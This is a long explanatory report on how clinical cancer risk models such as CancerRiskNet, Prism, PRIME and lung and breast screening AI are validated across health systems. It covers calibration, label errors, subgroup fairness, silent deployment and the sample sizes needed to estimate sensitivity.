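*A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (Placido, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes CancerRiskNet, a model trained on Denmark's national register of hospital diagnoses from 1977 to 2018. After filtering, the data covered 6.2 million patients, of whom 23,985 had pancreatic cancer. The model uses the order and dates of each patient's diagnosis codes to estimate the risk of pancreatic cancer within 3, 6, 12, 36 and 60 months. The researchers held back a random 10% of patients for the final test.

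On those patients, the best version had an AUROC of 0.879 for cancer within 36 months. A simple model that ignored the order and timing of the codes reached 0.807. When the group limited the best version to the codes for 23 known risk factors, out of about 2,000 codes, it reached 0.838, so the other codes also carry some information.

Placido and colleagues then ran the Danish model on a sample of about 3 million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They changed nothing except the format of the codes, and the AUROC dropped to 0.710. When they trained a new model from scratch on the veterans' records, it reached 0.775.

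The table also gives the lift among the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, and the share of cancers found that this lift implies. The group scored several partial histories for each patient, so these are strictly shares of histories that ended in cancer, not of people.

| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Lift in the top 0.1% | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | Danish patients | 0.879 | 104.6 | 10.5% |
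| Danish, unchanged | US veterans | 0.710 | 57.4 | 5.7% |
| Trained on veterans | US veterans | 0.775 | 80.4 | 8.0% |

Retraining recovered 0.065 of the 0.169 that the model's score had lost, or a little under two-fifths. The rest of the gap probably arose because pancreatic cancer was harder to predict from the veterans' records, since a model trained without any Danish data fell short by the same amount.

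One likely reason is that veterans resemble each other more than Danes do. Men made up 86% of the American sample and 97% of its cancer patients. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain that when patients are alike, their predicted risks are also alike, so the model is less able to tell them apart. They cite a study of 104 heart disease models, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on new data. About a third of that fall occurred because the new patients were more alike.

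The data for the retrained model also included only 3,418 cancers, a seventh of the Danish number. Zheng's group later had more than five times as many cancers from veterans' records. With the last three months of records hidden, their version that used only diagnoses reached 0.789, compared with 0.76 for Placido and colleagues' retrained model. The two tests differed in other ways, but more local data seems to have helped a little.

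### Why the records differ

The typical Danish patient had 22 diagnosis codes over 23 years, about one a year. The typical veteran had 188 over 12 years, about 16 a year, so by Danish standards an ordinary veteran's record looks like that of a very sick person.

Part of the difference comes from what each database collects. The Danish register covers the whole population but records only hospital contacts, not visits to family doctors. The veterans' database includes primary care. A Danish code for abdominal pain therefore means that somebody went to hospital with it, while the same code for a veteran may come from a routine appointment. A model trained on the Danish data would probably give the code too much weight in the United States.

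Placido and colleagues suggest several other causes. Doctors in the two systems differ in how often they enter codes, and patients differ in how readily they seek care. American billing rules can encourage some codes and discourage others. Veterans also join and leave their health system, whereas Danes have a lifetime number that links all their records. The group did not test how much each cause contributed.

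A model can come to rely on a hospital's habits without anyone noticing. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips from patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's performance had come from how the hospital handled patients it already suspected of having a fracture, and another hospital may handle them differently.

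### Exclusion windows

In the weeks before a cancer diagnosis, a patient's record fills with the symptoms and tests that led to it. About 15% of the codes for people with pancreatic cancer in the Danish data were from the last three months before diagnosis, compared with 8.5% among veterans, so the Danish model could rely more heavily on codes from those months.

For cancers less than six months away, the most influential codes included jaundice, bile duct disease, abdominal pain, weight loss and tumours of the digestive organs. A doctor seeing these codes would already suspect pancreatic cancer, and a tumour code may be a provisional label for the same cancer. Type 2 diabetes had more influence for cancers further away.

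An exclusion window removes the codes recorded in the last months before diagnosis. With windows of 3, 6 and 12 months, the AUROC of CancerRiskNet, the Danish model, fell from 0.879 to 0.843, 0.829 and 0.827. Prism, which uses a six-month window, has an AUROC of 0.826, so CancerRiskNet's apparent lead shrinks from 0.053 to 0.003 when both have the same window.

These seemingly small falls have a large effect at a strict cut-off. Placido and colleagues considered a programme that scans the 1,000 highest-risk people in every million aged 50 or over. With all the data, the PPV for cancer within 12 months was 0.32, so about 320 of the 1,000 would develop the cancer in that time. With the last three months of data hidden, the PPV was 0.07, or about 70 people.

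The lower figure better describes early detection. A live programme would have every code up to the day it ran the model, so about a third of the people it flagged might well have cancer. But doctors would already be close to diagnosing most of the extra 250, and a flag would bring those diagnoses forward by a few weeks at most. Placido and colleagues treat the 70 as a conservative estimate of the patients the model would newly identify.

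Even a PPV of 0.07 is probably high for an ordinary population. The lift at that cut-off was 58.7, which implies that about 119 of every 100,000 histories in the test led to cancer within a year. PRIME's test population had 54 cases per 100,000 a year, and at that rate the same model and cut-off would give a PPV of about 0.03. The lift also implies that the programme would find only 5.9% of the cancers diagnosed in the following year.

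A three-month window may also be too short, since a tumour that doctors find four months later may already have spread. In the Danish data, the model's sensitivity at one fixed cut-off was 8% for cancers about a year away and 4% for those about three years away. Researchers can keep the full record instead of choosing what to delete, and count a flag as a success only if it comes long enough before the diagnosis. Jia and colleagues did this in Prism's simulated programme, counting only flags raised 6 to 18 months before diagnosis.

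### When the cancer code is wrong

Testing a model also requires knowing who really had the cancer. Most studies of records models rely on diagnosis codes for this, but in the veterans' data those codes were a poor guide. They rarely missed a cancer, since 94.9% of patients in the veterans' cancer registry, where trained staff check each case by hand, had a code. But there were many extra codes, and only 32.4% of patients with a pancreatic cancer code appeared in the registry.

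Some of those codes were plain errors, and others came from visits to rule the cancer out or from notes about a patient's medical history. Some patients did have pancreatic cancer but were treated outside the veterans' system, so the true error rate is lower than 67.6%. Zheng's group estimated it at nearly half. In Denmark, 88% of the coded cases were in the national cancer registry.

Label errors can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 people, 90 of them later receive a pancreatic cancer code, and a third of those codes are right. The study would report a PPV of 9%, but the true figure would be 3%. An inflated PPV is likely when the wrongly coded people have suspicious histories, such as a cyst that needed checking, because the model will flag them too.

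If the wrong codes fall on people at random, they lower the measured AUROC instead, because the model cannot predict them and ranks those people no better than chance. Suppose two-thirds of the people coded as having cancer do not have it. A model with a true AUROC of 0.85 would then score about 0.62, because the one-third who have cancer would outrank 85% of healthy people on average, and the rest would outrank only half.

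Placido and colleagues avoided most label error by counting a veteran as a cancer patient only if the code and the registry agreed, so label error explains little of the fall to 0.710. But they also removed the patients for whom the two sources disagreed, which would be roughly 8,000 people in a sample of 3 million. The top 0.1% of that sample is only 3,000 people, so if many of the removed patients would have scored high, a live programme would raise more false alarms than the test suggests.

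### Later, elsewhere or in another health system

External validation means testing a model, unchanged, on people from a place, period or health system it was not built on. How much we can learn from the test depends on which of these is different.

| Test | What is new | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Only the patients | CancerRiskNet on the Danes held back from training | 0.879 |
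| Temporal | The period | Prism, trained on records up to April 2020 and tested on people enrolled in the next year | 0.826 |
| Geographic | The place | Mayo Clinic group's records model, each site left out in turn | 0.837 |
| Health system | How doctors record care and who pays for it | CancerRiskNet on US veterans | 0.710 |

The scores come from different data and cover different prediction periods, so comparing them does not show which model is better. Only the first and last rows describe the same model.

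An internal test mainly catches overfitting, where a model has memorised quirks of the patients it learned from. A temporal test can also catch changes in coding, treatment or the population. Van Calster and colleagues describe models that predicted kidney injury among patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003. Over the next nine years, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

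Varghese and colleagues tested their model geographically by training it on all sites but one, testing it on the remaining site, and repeating this for each site. The AUROC was 0.837 one year before diagnosis, 0.797 two years before and 0.760 three years before. This is a fairer test than a random split, but sites that share staff, software and coding rules are much more alike than Denmark and the US veterans' system.

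PRIME, the American model with 19 predictors, was tested twice outside its training data. Its AUROC over three years was 0.75 in the 23 health systems that supplied that data, 0.75 in 31 others, and 0.71 among about 500,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research study. This drop is much smaller than CancerRiskNet's, possibly because PRIME was trained on data from many health systems and uses a few inputs, such as blood group and smoking, whose meaning changes little between countries. But PRIME had a lower AUROC than CancerRiskNet at home, and the two models had the same AUROC abroad.

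Few tools have been tested even once on data from outside their own development. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) reports on a review that found 91 new lung cancer screening and nodule tools, few of which had been externally validated or checked for calibration. *Performance of risk prediction models for pancreatic cancer*, a review of models for people with new diabetes, found that most studies tested models only on their own data. The few independent tests were mostly of ENDPAC, a simple score from the Mayo Clinic.

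The test a tool needs depends on where people will use it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that a hospital using its own model can rely on later data from the same hospital, followed by a trial run that does not affect care. A company that sells one model to many hospitals needs results from several of them.

### Losing the ranking and losing the calibration

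At a new site, a model may rank patients by risk less accurately, which lowers its AUROC, or it may lose calibration while its AUROC stays the same. These failures need different remedies. Van Calster and colleagues find that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking.

The earlier bell-curve example, in which scores average 100 for healthy people and 120 for people with cancer, can show how a loss of calibration affects a screening programme. Suppose doctors at a new site enter more codes for everybody, which raises every score by four points. The table assumes a million people at each site, 300 of whom will have the cancer.

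| | Cut-off | AUROC | False alarms | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home site | 135 | 0.83 | 9,800 | 48 |
| New site, same cut-off | 135 | 0.83 | 19,400 | 70 |
| New site, adjusted cut-off | 139 | 0.83 | 9,800 | 48 |

The AUROC is the same because the gap between the two groups has not changed. But the programme at the new site flags almost twice as many people, and its false alarms per cancer found rise from about 206 to 279. A hospital that had planned around the published figures would run out of scanner time halfway through the list. Its planners could not have foreseen this from a study that reported only the AUROC.

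EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated them in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, although its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died.

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted risks without retraining it. Researchers usually fit two numbers to local data, one that shifts all the risks up or down and one that stretches them apart or squeezes them together. Neither changes the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. *The urinary-metabolite-based lung cancer index (uLCI)* describes a urine test score for lung cancer that was well calibrated among patients in Maryland but poorly calibrated in Colorado. The score also ranked patients less well in Colorado, with an AUROC of 0.70 among people who had smoked, compared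 with 0.88 in Maryland. Recalibration improved the fit in Colorado but left the AUROC unchanged.

Varghese and colleagues built a correction into their model that adjusts its output for how common the cancer is in each population. Their sample had about one person with pancreatic cancer for every 29 without. In a population with 54 cases per 100,000 people a year, the odds of cancer are about 63 times lower, so the correction divides each patient's predicted odds by about 63. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 0.4%. The correction works only if the model separates people with cancer from those without it as well in the new population as it did in the old one.

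A programme that flags a fixed share of people, such as the highest-scoring 1%, avoids the problem because it needs only the ranking. But its staff would not know the actual risk of the people they invited, so they could not accurately explain what a flag meant.

### Sixteen lung cancer models in four groups

A model that is well calibrated for a whole population can also be poorly calibrated for some groups within it. The largest test of this for cancer screening, *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Feng, Guida and colleagues, June 2026), compared 16 models on 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 who had smoked. The participants came from 12 long-running studies and were about 91% White, 6% Black, 1.5% Hispanic and 1% Asian.

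The researchers set each model's cut-off to select 38% of participants, the same share as the Task Force's rule on age and smoking. On average, every model did better than the rule. According to epocrates' *Lung cancer risk models beat USPSTF criteria* (2026), the rule selects 54.7 people for each lung cancer, compared with 36.5 for PLCOm2012, the best model, and 40.1 for LYFS-CT. The differences between the four groups in this measure also shrank.

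In a study led by IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, 11 of the 16 lung cancer risk models predicted fewer than 75 cancers among Black participants for every 100 that occurred. Fifteen models ranked Black participants by risk less accurately than White ones, and 13 ranked Asian participants less accurately than any other group. IARC's statement on the study, *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026), notes that researchers had developed the models mainly from data on White people. ALARM, a model developed from a Chinese population, ranked Asian participants more accurately than any Western model did, which supports the view that the development data help explain these gaps.

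Underestimating a group's risk makes the cut-off stricter for that group. Suppose a programme invites people with a predicted risk of at least 1.5%, and the model predicts 75 cancers among Black smokers for every 100 that occur. If the shortfall is the same at every level of risk, a Black smoker needs a true risk of 2% to be invited, compared with 1.5% for somebody from a group with accurate predictions. Adjusting the cut-off for the whole population, as in the bell-curve example, would not remove this difference.

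Recalibrating a model for each group might make its risk estimates more accurate in a new population. *Risk Model-Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* tested PLCOm2012 on the Multiethnic Cohort, an American study that began enrolling people in 1993. Physician's Weekly reports that the model had a good overall AUROC of 0.79 but underestimated risk for Latino, Japanese American and Native Hawaiian participants. Their respective values were 2.45, 1.66 and 1.39 on a calibration measure where 1 is ideal. After the researchers recalibrated the model on the cohort's data, the values for all groups were between 0.79 and 1.4.

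The two studies do not fully agree. In *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations*, Wong summarizes Feng and colleagues' results and describes the predictions for Hispanic and Asian participants as generally well calibrated, though uncertain. The Hispanic and Asian samples in Feng and colleagues' study were small, and both labels cover people with very different origins and smoking habits. A result for "Asian participants" in one set of studies may not hold for Japanese Americans in another.

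The best model also depends on which measure a programme wants to make equal across racial and ethnic groups. Under the Task Force's rule, 39% of White participants qualified for screening, compared with 34% of Black participants and 28% of Hispanic and Asian participants. Wong reports that six models raised both the share of Black participants who qualified and the share of their cancers found. None meaningfully did so for Hispanic or Asian participants. Feng and colleagues concluded that no model could do best on the number of people who qualify, sensitivity and efficiency while narrowing the gaps between groups. They favoured PLCOm2012 and LYFS-CT on efficiency, but according to epocrates, a programme aiming for equal sensitivity would choose differently.

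Nine in ten participants were White, so a single AUROC would have been close to the figure for White people and hidden most of the differences between groups. An overall figure could hide differences in the pancreatic models too. Placido and colleagues' American data included only 128 women with cancer, too few to show how well the model works for women.

### Retrain locally, or build one general model?

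Placido and colleagues concluded that health systems that differ substantially each need their own trained model. They say a small system could instead use a model trained elsewhere after checking it on its own patients, because checking a model takes less data than training one.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that a model which uses information about how a hospital delivers care should not be expected to work everywhere. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, because the patients and care differ so much. They propose testing a model at each site before use and regularly afterwards. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system. After criticism of its performance in practice, its developer said it would tune the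 model to each hospital's patients.

Local training is difficult mainly because rare cancers supply few cases. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained at a single hospital system became competitive with shared ones after about 3,000 examples. But those models predicted events in intensive care, several of which happen to around one patient in ten, so 3,000 patients would include about 300 cases of each. Pancreatic cancer occurs at a rate of 54 cases per 100,000 adults a year. At that rate, 3,000 adults would include one or two cases, and a health system would need more than half a million adults to see 300 in a year.

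Supporters of a general model think much of the gap between countries comes from differences in their medical codes. Sun and colleagues note that a drug with one code in American data may have hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. They used official conversion tables and a large language model to put both countries' codes into one vocabulary, then trained their multi-disease model on data from more than five million patients in the two countries.

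Researchers tested the model on records from Stanford's hospitals, which had supplied none of its training data. After seeing between 1 and 128 local patients with each of six diseases, including pancreatic cancer, it predicted new diagnoses better than an earlier model that had learned from millions of Stanford patients. This is good evidence that general training can replace a lot of local data, but the model still needed some local cases. Even after translation, its sensitivity across 11 diseases at 99% specificity was over 70% in Taiwan, compared with over 40% in the United States.

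Two studies of hospital outcomes suggest that what a model learns from one set of patient records carries over only partly to another. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) compared models of American hospital patients that had no earlier training, earlier training on Taiwanese records, or earlier training on records from the same American hospital. The Taiwanese records gave about three-quarters of the improvement that local ones did in predicting deaths, and about two-thirds in predicting long stays. Burkhart and colleagues moved models between three American health systems. Models that had first learned to predict the next event in a patient's record lost 0.025 in AUROC, while a standard method based on decision trees lost 0.079. But where a site had plenty of its own data, training on all three sites together raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816.

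General training therefore helps most where local data are scarce, as they are for pancreatic cancer in all but the largest health systems. A sensible approach is to start with a general model, recalibrate it on local patients, and retrain it only if it still ranks patients poorly and there are enough local cancer cases to train on. All of these studies used past records, and neither of the last two involved cancer.

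Van Calster and colleagues argue that testing can never validate a model permanently, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Each validation describes one setting at one moment. They cite a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the range to expect in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. A developer who had tested it in only one place could have reported almost any figure in that range. Van Calster and colleagues therefore object to journals that require "an external validation" of every new model, which they say encourages authors to pick a setting where the result is good.

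*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that people can mistake the word "validated" for approval to use a model on patients. A health system still has to decide when to use a model, however, and a rule that no model is ever validated provides no criterion for that decision. Van Calster and colleagues partly address this. They would find good results from tens of varied sites reassuring, particularly if the results differed little, but would still want a local test before use and monitoring afterwards.

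Using a model changes the records it relies on, which complicates monitoring. Once a programme starts to scan the people the model flags, their records fill with scans, cysts and follow-up visits that would not otherwise appear there. If the programme later retrains the model on those records, the model may learn to flag people because an earlier version did.

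## What must a prospective validation show, and how large must it be?

In a prospective validation, researchers stop changing the model, score current patients and wait to see who develops cancer. In the first such test, usually nobody acts on the model's flags, so they cannot distort the records. The results for CATCH-FM, CancerRiskNet and Prism all came from past records, in which the outcomes already existed when the researchers designed the test.

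Three designs usually follow one another, each more expensive than the one before.

| Design | What happens to flagged people | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | Nothing, because nobody sees the flags | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and calibration on live data | Whether a scan would have found the cancers |
| Single-arm study | Doctors offer all of them the next test | How many accept, what the tests find, complications | Sensitivity, unless researchers also follow unflagged people; whether anyone lives longer |
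| Randomised trial | Doctors offer the test to a group picked by chance | Whether late-stage cancers and deaths fall | Why the programme failed, if it fails |

### Running the model silently

In a silent deployment, the model runs on the health system's live data and stores each person's score with a date. Months or years later, researchers link the scores to a cancer registry and count true and false alarms as they would in a retrospective test. The registry records cancers the same way for flagged and unflagged people, and its staff do not know whom the model flagged. Using it also avoids most of the labeling errors found in diagnosis codes.

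Live data are less complete than a research extract pulled years later, because a live record may lack last week's blood results or a diagnosis that the clinic has not coded yet.

Appelbaum's group is testing Prism this way in a study registered as NCT05973331. According to MedPath's *Prospective Validation of an EHR-based Pancreatic Cancer Risk Model*, the cohort includes all 6,134,060 people aged 40 or over who had at least two visits in the previous year to one of 44 American health care organisations and had never had pancreatic cancer. The researchers give each person a risk score and follow them for up to three years.

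The study started in April 2023 and is planned to end in September 2026, according to Syfrah (2023), a site that lists clinical trials. The site's copy of the registry record, last updated in April 2026, shows the study as active but no longer recruiting, with no results.

The registered plan is detailed enough to hold the researchers to. They will report AUROC and calibration at six months and at one, two and three years, for the whole cohort and by age, sex, race and region. They will measure calibration without first recalibrating the model. They will also record how long before diagnosis the model flagged patients and each tumour's stage at diagnosis.

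The plan sets two cut-offs for the neural network. People with a predicted one-year risk of at least 0.1834% would go straight to screening, and those with a risk between 0.0574% and 0.1834% would have a blood marker test. The group expects a sensitivity of about 46% at the lower cut-off, where specificity is 85%. In their simulated programme, Prism had found 54.6% of cancers at almost the same specificity.

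The live study requires only two visits in a year, so it also includes many people whom the earlier study excluded because their records had too little data. If Prism does worse on such records, the live study should show it.

Finding a cancer at stage 3 does not show what it looked like a year earlier, so we cannot tell from the stage at diagnosis whether an MRI scan on the day the tool flagged the patient would have revealed a tumour.

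Researchers who run a model silently also hold a list of people at raised risk and tell none of them. This is easy to defend for Prism, because a person exactly at the upper cut-off has about a 1 in 545 chance of developing the cancer within a year, and nobody has shown that scanning such people helps them. It would be harder to defend for CancerRiskNet run on complete records, because about a third of the highest scorers would develop the cancer within a year.

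### Fixing the cut-off before the outcomes arrive

A silent deployment tests a tool only if the model and the cut-off stay the same throughout. Researchers who choose the cut-off after seeing who developed cancer will fit it to those patients. If a study includes ten cancers and the researchers set the cut-off just below the lowest of the ten scores, sensitivity in the study will be 100%, but the same cut-off would catch only 91% of new cancers on average. With three cancers in the study, it would catch three in four. Choosing between several versions of the model at the same time makes the bias worse.

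A model can still be adjusted to each new site if the study begins with a tuning period, fixes the cut-off at the end of it, and then starts counting again from zero.

A British study of breast screening shows why the tuning period matters. In the NHS, two people read each mammogram and a panel settles disagreements, which is called arbitration. At some centres the panel also reviews cases where both readers want to recall the woman. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google software that would replace the second reader, which is a rule-out use.

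On past mammograms from 115,973 women, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016, the software found more cancers than the first human reader, but its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the reader. It would have recalled 6.5% of women. The researchers had chosen each service's cut-off using older images from that service.

They then ran the software silently at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024, on 9,266 women. After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Every extra recall would have gone to an arbitration panel, so the panels would have had far more work than the retrospective study suggested.

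The software ranked the new images as well as the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both when the group counted cancers in the same way. As in the earlier bell-curve example, the scores had shifted while the cut-off stayed the same. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer X-ray machines. In the retrospective data, the software recalled 10.9% of women on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% on the older one from the same manufacturer. The human readers also recalled fewer healthy women than in 2016.

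No cancer outcomes were available after two weeks, so the group used the recall rate as a stand-in. Almost everyone a screening tool flags is healthy, so the recall rate closely tracks the false alarm rate. The group's target was for the software's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The readers recalled 4.7% of women at both services. With a new cut-off, the software recalled 6.7% at the first, which met the target, and 10% at the second, which did not.

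The researchers reported results separately for the 3,678 women before the cut-off changed and the 5,588 women after. Only the later results test the new cut-off.

The live run also exposed practical problems that testing on archived images would have missed. The national screening software could not automatically receive the AI's results, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not give. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed used a paper-based reading process.

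### Counting cancers, then counting people

Only people with cancer contribute to a sensitivity figure, so its precision depends on how many cancers a study includes, whatever the total number of participants. If the true sensitivity is *s* and the researchers want a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance *d* on either side, they need roughly this many cancers:

*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *d*²

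Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 93 cancers (3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01). If 10 people in 100,000 develop the cancer each year, a study needs about 930,000 person-years of follow-up to include 93 cases, for example 930,000 people followed for one year. Halving the margin of error quadruples the size of the study.

| Margin around a sensitivity of 60% | Cancers needed | Person-years at 10 per 100,000 | At 54 per 100,000 | At 200 per 100,000 |
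|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 930,000 | 172,000 | 46,500 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 3.7 million | 683,000 | 184,500 |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 10.3 million | 1.9 million | 512,500 |

The middle column uses the pancreatic cancer rate among the Americans aged 40 or over on whom PRIME's developers tested their model. At that rate, Prism's live cohort would have about 3,300 new cases a year, enough to measure a sensitivity of 36% to within two percentage points. Sensitivity could also be measured in smaller groups. A group making up 6% of the cohort would have about 200 cases a year, for a margin of about seven points.

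Specificity can be measured with far fewer people than sensitivity. By the same formula, estimating a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 cancer-free people. The study of 930,000 people would therefore estimate specificity to within 0.02 points, but sensitivity only to within ten. At a specificity of 99.9%, a margin of 0.1 points would be as large as the whole false alarm rate. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 points takes about 96,000 cancer-free people.

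A study can enroll fewer people if it follows them for longer. Following 93,000 people for ten years also gives 930,000 person-years, but by the end the researchers would be evaluating ten-year-old scores unless they rescored everyone each year.

To test the software's fairness, Kelly and colleagues recommend 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in every subgroup, enough to compare it with human readers to within five points. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate in their own data, 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 20,000 to 26,000. Their live run found 73 cancers in all.

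### RADAR's 13 out of 13

The smallest studies often produce the most striking figures. *Cambridge AI Detects All 13 Kidney Cancers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RADAR, University of Cambridge software that looks for kidney cancer on CT scans, flagged all 13 confirmed cancers among 3,999 people in the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial. *Nature Health* published the result on 4 December 2026. RADAR reads the screening scan rather than choosing who has one, but the same arithmetic applies to a pre-screening tool.

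The formula above fails here because an observed sensitivity of 100% would give a margin of zero. An exact method finds the lowest true sensitivity at which detecting all 13 cancers would still be plausible. If RADAR's true sensitivity for kidney cancer were 75.3%, it would still find 13 out of 13 in one study in 40 (0.753¹³ = 0.025), so the 95% interval runs from 75% to 100%. To rule out a sensitivity below 90%, RADAR would have needed to find 36 out of 36 kidney cancers, which at the trial's cancer rate means scanning about 11,000 people.

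A programme would also need to know RADAR's false alarm rate before it could plan. In the trial, 3,986 people had no confirmed kidney cancer, so each percentage point on that rate would mean about 40 people called back, or three for every cancer found. Perfect sensitivity on 13 cancers is compatible with a false alarm rate of 1% or 20%, and the trial is large enough to distinguish those rates easily.

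The 13 cancers also include only those that doctors found and confirmed under the microscope. If radiologists missed a small tumour, nobody would have taken a biopsy, and RADAR's failure to flag it would not count as a miss until the tumour caused symptoms.

The participants were not typical either. The trial added an abdominal scan to lung cancer screening, and Stewart, Godoy and Farquhar (2025), in *Abdominal non-contrast Computed Tomography scanning to screen for kidney cancer*, list as limitations the fixed age range and that everyone had already attended lung screening. Thirteen cancers in 3,999 people is 325 per 100,000, but a first scan finds tumours that have built up over several years, so later rounds would probably find fewer.

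### From healthy controls to people at risk

A blood test for pancreatic cancer shows how much a result can change between study designs. *Development and Prospective Validation of a Cell-free DNA-Based Model (2026)* describes a model that analyses DNA fragments in the blood. In a case-control study of 232 patients and 235 healthy people, its AUROC was 0.98 in the training data and 0.96 in the validation data. The researchers then followed 1,926 people with diabetes and obesity, and the model detected 75% of the pancreatic cancers, up to 298 days before diagnosis.

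The cohort is much closer to how a clinic would use the test. Someone with diabetes and obesity is harder to tell apart from a cancer patient than a healthy volunteer is, and the researchers took blood before anyone knew who had cancer. The 75% sensitivity is therefore better evidence than the AUROC of 0.96, but it is far less precise. In the Houston clinic described earlier, between 0.3% and 0.4% of people with new diabetes had pancreatic cancer. At a similar rate, 1,926 people would include six to eight cases. If there were eight, the model found six, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 35% to 97%.

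The model also found every cancer at stage 0, before the tumour had invaded the surrounding tissue. Doctors most want to find cancer at this stage, but there were so few cancers in total that this result may rest on one or two people. The 298 days are the longest lead time in the cohort, so most patients had less.

### Which cancers count as missed

A sensitivity figure becomes more precise as the number of cancers grows, but its value also depends on which cancers the researchers count. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Kelly and colleagues' study, illustrates this. It compared two human readers with one human reader plus the Google software, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, repeated the arbitration, and the researchers counted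 every cancer found within 39 months.

Screening found 352 of the 723 cancers at the time. Another 136 were interval cancers, which caused symptoms after a negative result and before the next invitation. The remaining 235 were found at the next screening round, about three years later. The middle row of the table combines the published shares.

| Cancers counted | Number | Two human readers | One reader plus AI |
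|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 352 | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Plus interval cancers | 488 | 68% | 69% |
| Plus cancers found at the next round | 723 | 48.0% | 49.2% |

The readers, the software and the women are the same in every row. Kelly and colleagues' estimate of the software's sensitivity also depended on which cancers they counted. It was 54% when they counted all cancers within 39 months and 91% when they counted only those found at screening.

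Neither end of the range is the true sensitivity. The top row includes only cancers that human readers caught, so the software could at best equal them. The bottom row includes tumours that may have been invisible, or may not have existed, at the time of the mammogram, so no reader could reach 100%. The longer follow-up is still the better test of a new tool, because it counts the tool's detection of cancers that readers missed. It is also the only practical way to learn about women whom the software would have recalled and the readers did not, since nobody examined those women further at the time.

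The sensitivity of a model that uses health records also depends on the length of follow-up. Suppose a tool flags 60 of the 100 people diagnosed within a year, and 20 of the 100 diagnosed in each of the next two years. Its sensitivity is 60% over one year and 33% over three. Researchers have to choose the period before they see the results, so that they cannot pick whichever figure looks better.

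Warren and colleagues' study also shows that a tool's accuracy on its own does not predict what happens when people work with it. Before arbitration, one reader paired with the software would have recalled about a third of the women with interval or next-round cancers, compared with about one in seven for two human readers. After arbitration, the reader and software recalled 8.8% of women with interval cancers and 8.1% of those with next-round cancers, compared with 5.9% and 5.5% for two human readers. The arbitration panels had overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom had an interval or next-round cancer.

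The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of those women, and in 36 of them the software had not marked the right place. A retrospective test that scores each woman only as recalled or not would count these 36 cases as successes. A panel that looked at the marked spot and saw healthy tissue would reasonably send the woman home.

Warren and colleagues set out to show that the software was no more than five percentage points worse than the second reader. With 723 cancers, a five-point drop would mean 36 more missed cancers, which is a generous allowance for a tool that removes care. The software did 1.2 points better, and the lower end of the confidence interval was a loss of 0.7 points, well within the margin. It halved the number of first readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%.

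### Scanning the people the tool flags

In a single-arm study, doctors see the flags and offer every flagged person the next test. The researchers learn how many people accept, how many scans show ambiguous findings, what complications follow and what stage the tumours are.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer that runs its own hospitals, is conducting a prospective study for pancreatic cancer. *PRedictiOn Algorithms for the DeTECTion of Early Stage Pancreatic Cancer (PRO-TECT)*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva (NCT04883450), has a single group of 126 people aged 50 to 84 whom the organisation's model put at raised risk of the disease over 18 months. Each is offered an MRI scan. The study is active but no longer recruiting, and the listing gives no results.

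A study of this size can show whether a hospital can run such a programme, but it can hardly measure the model's accuracy. If the participants' average risk were 1%, the level at which Wu and colleagues invited patients, the researchers would expect to find one or two cancers and would have a 28% chance of finding none. If they found one, the 95% confidence interval for PPV would run from 0.02% to 4.3%. That range includes both the 3% at which NICE recommends urgent referral and values far too low to justify scanning anyone.

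The entry rules further limit who the result applies to. Participants needed a recent weight, blood sugar measurement and liver enzyme result in their record, so the study left out people who seldom see a doctor. It also excluded people with a pacemaker, severe heart failure or end-stage kidney disease, some of whom a model in clinical use would flag.

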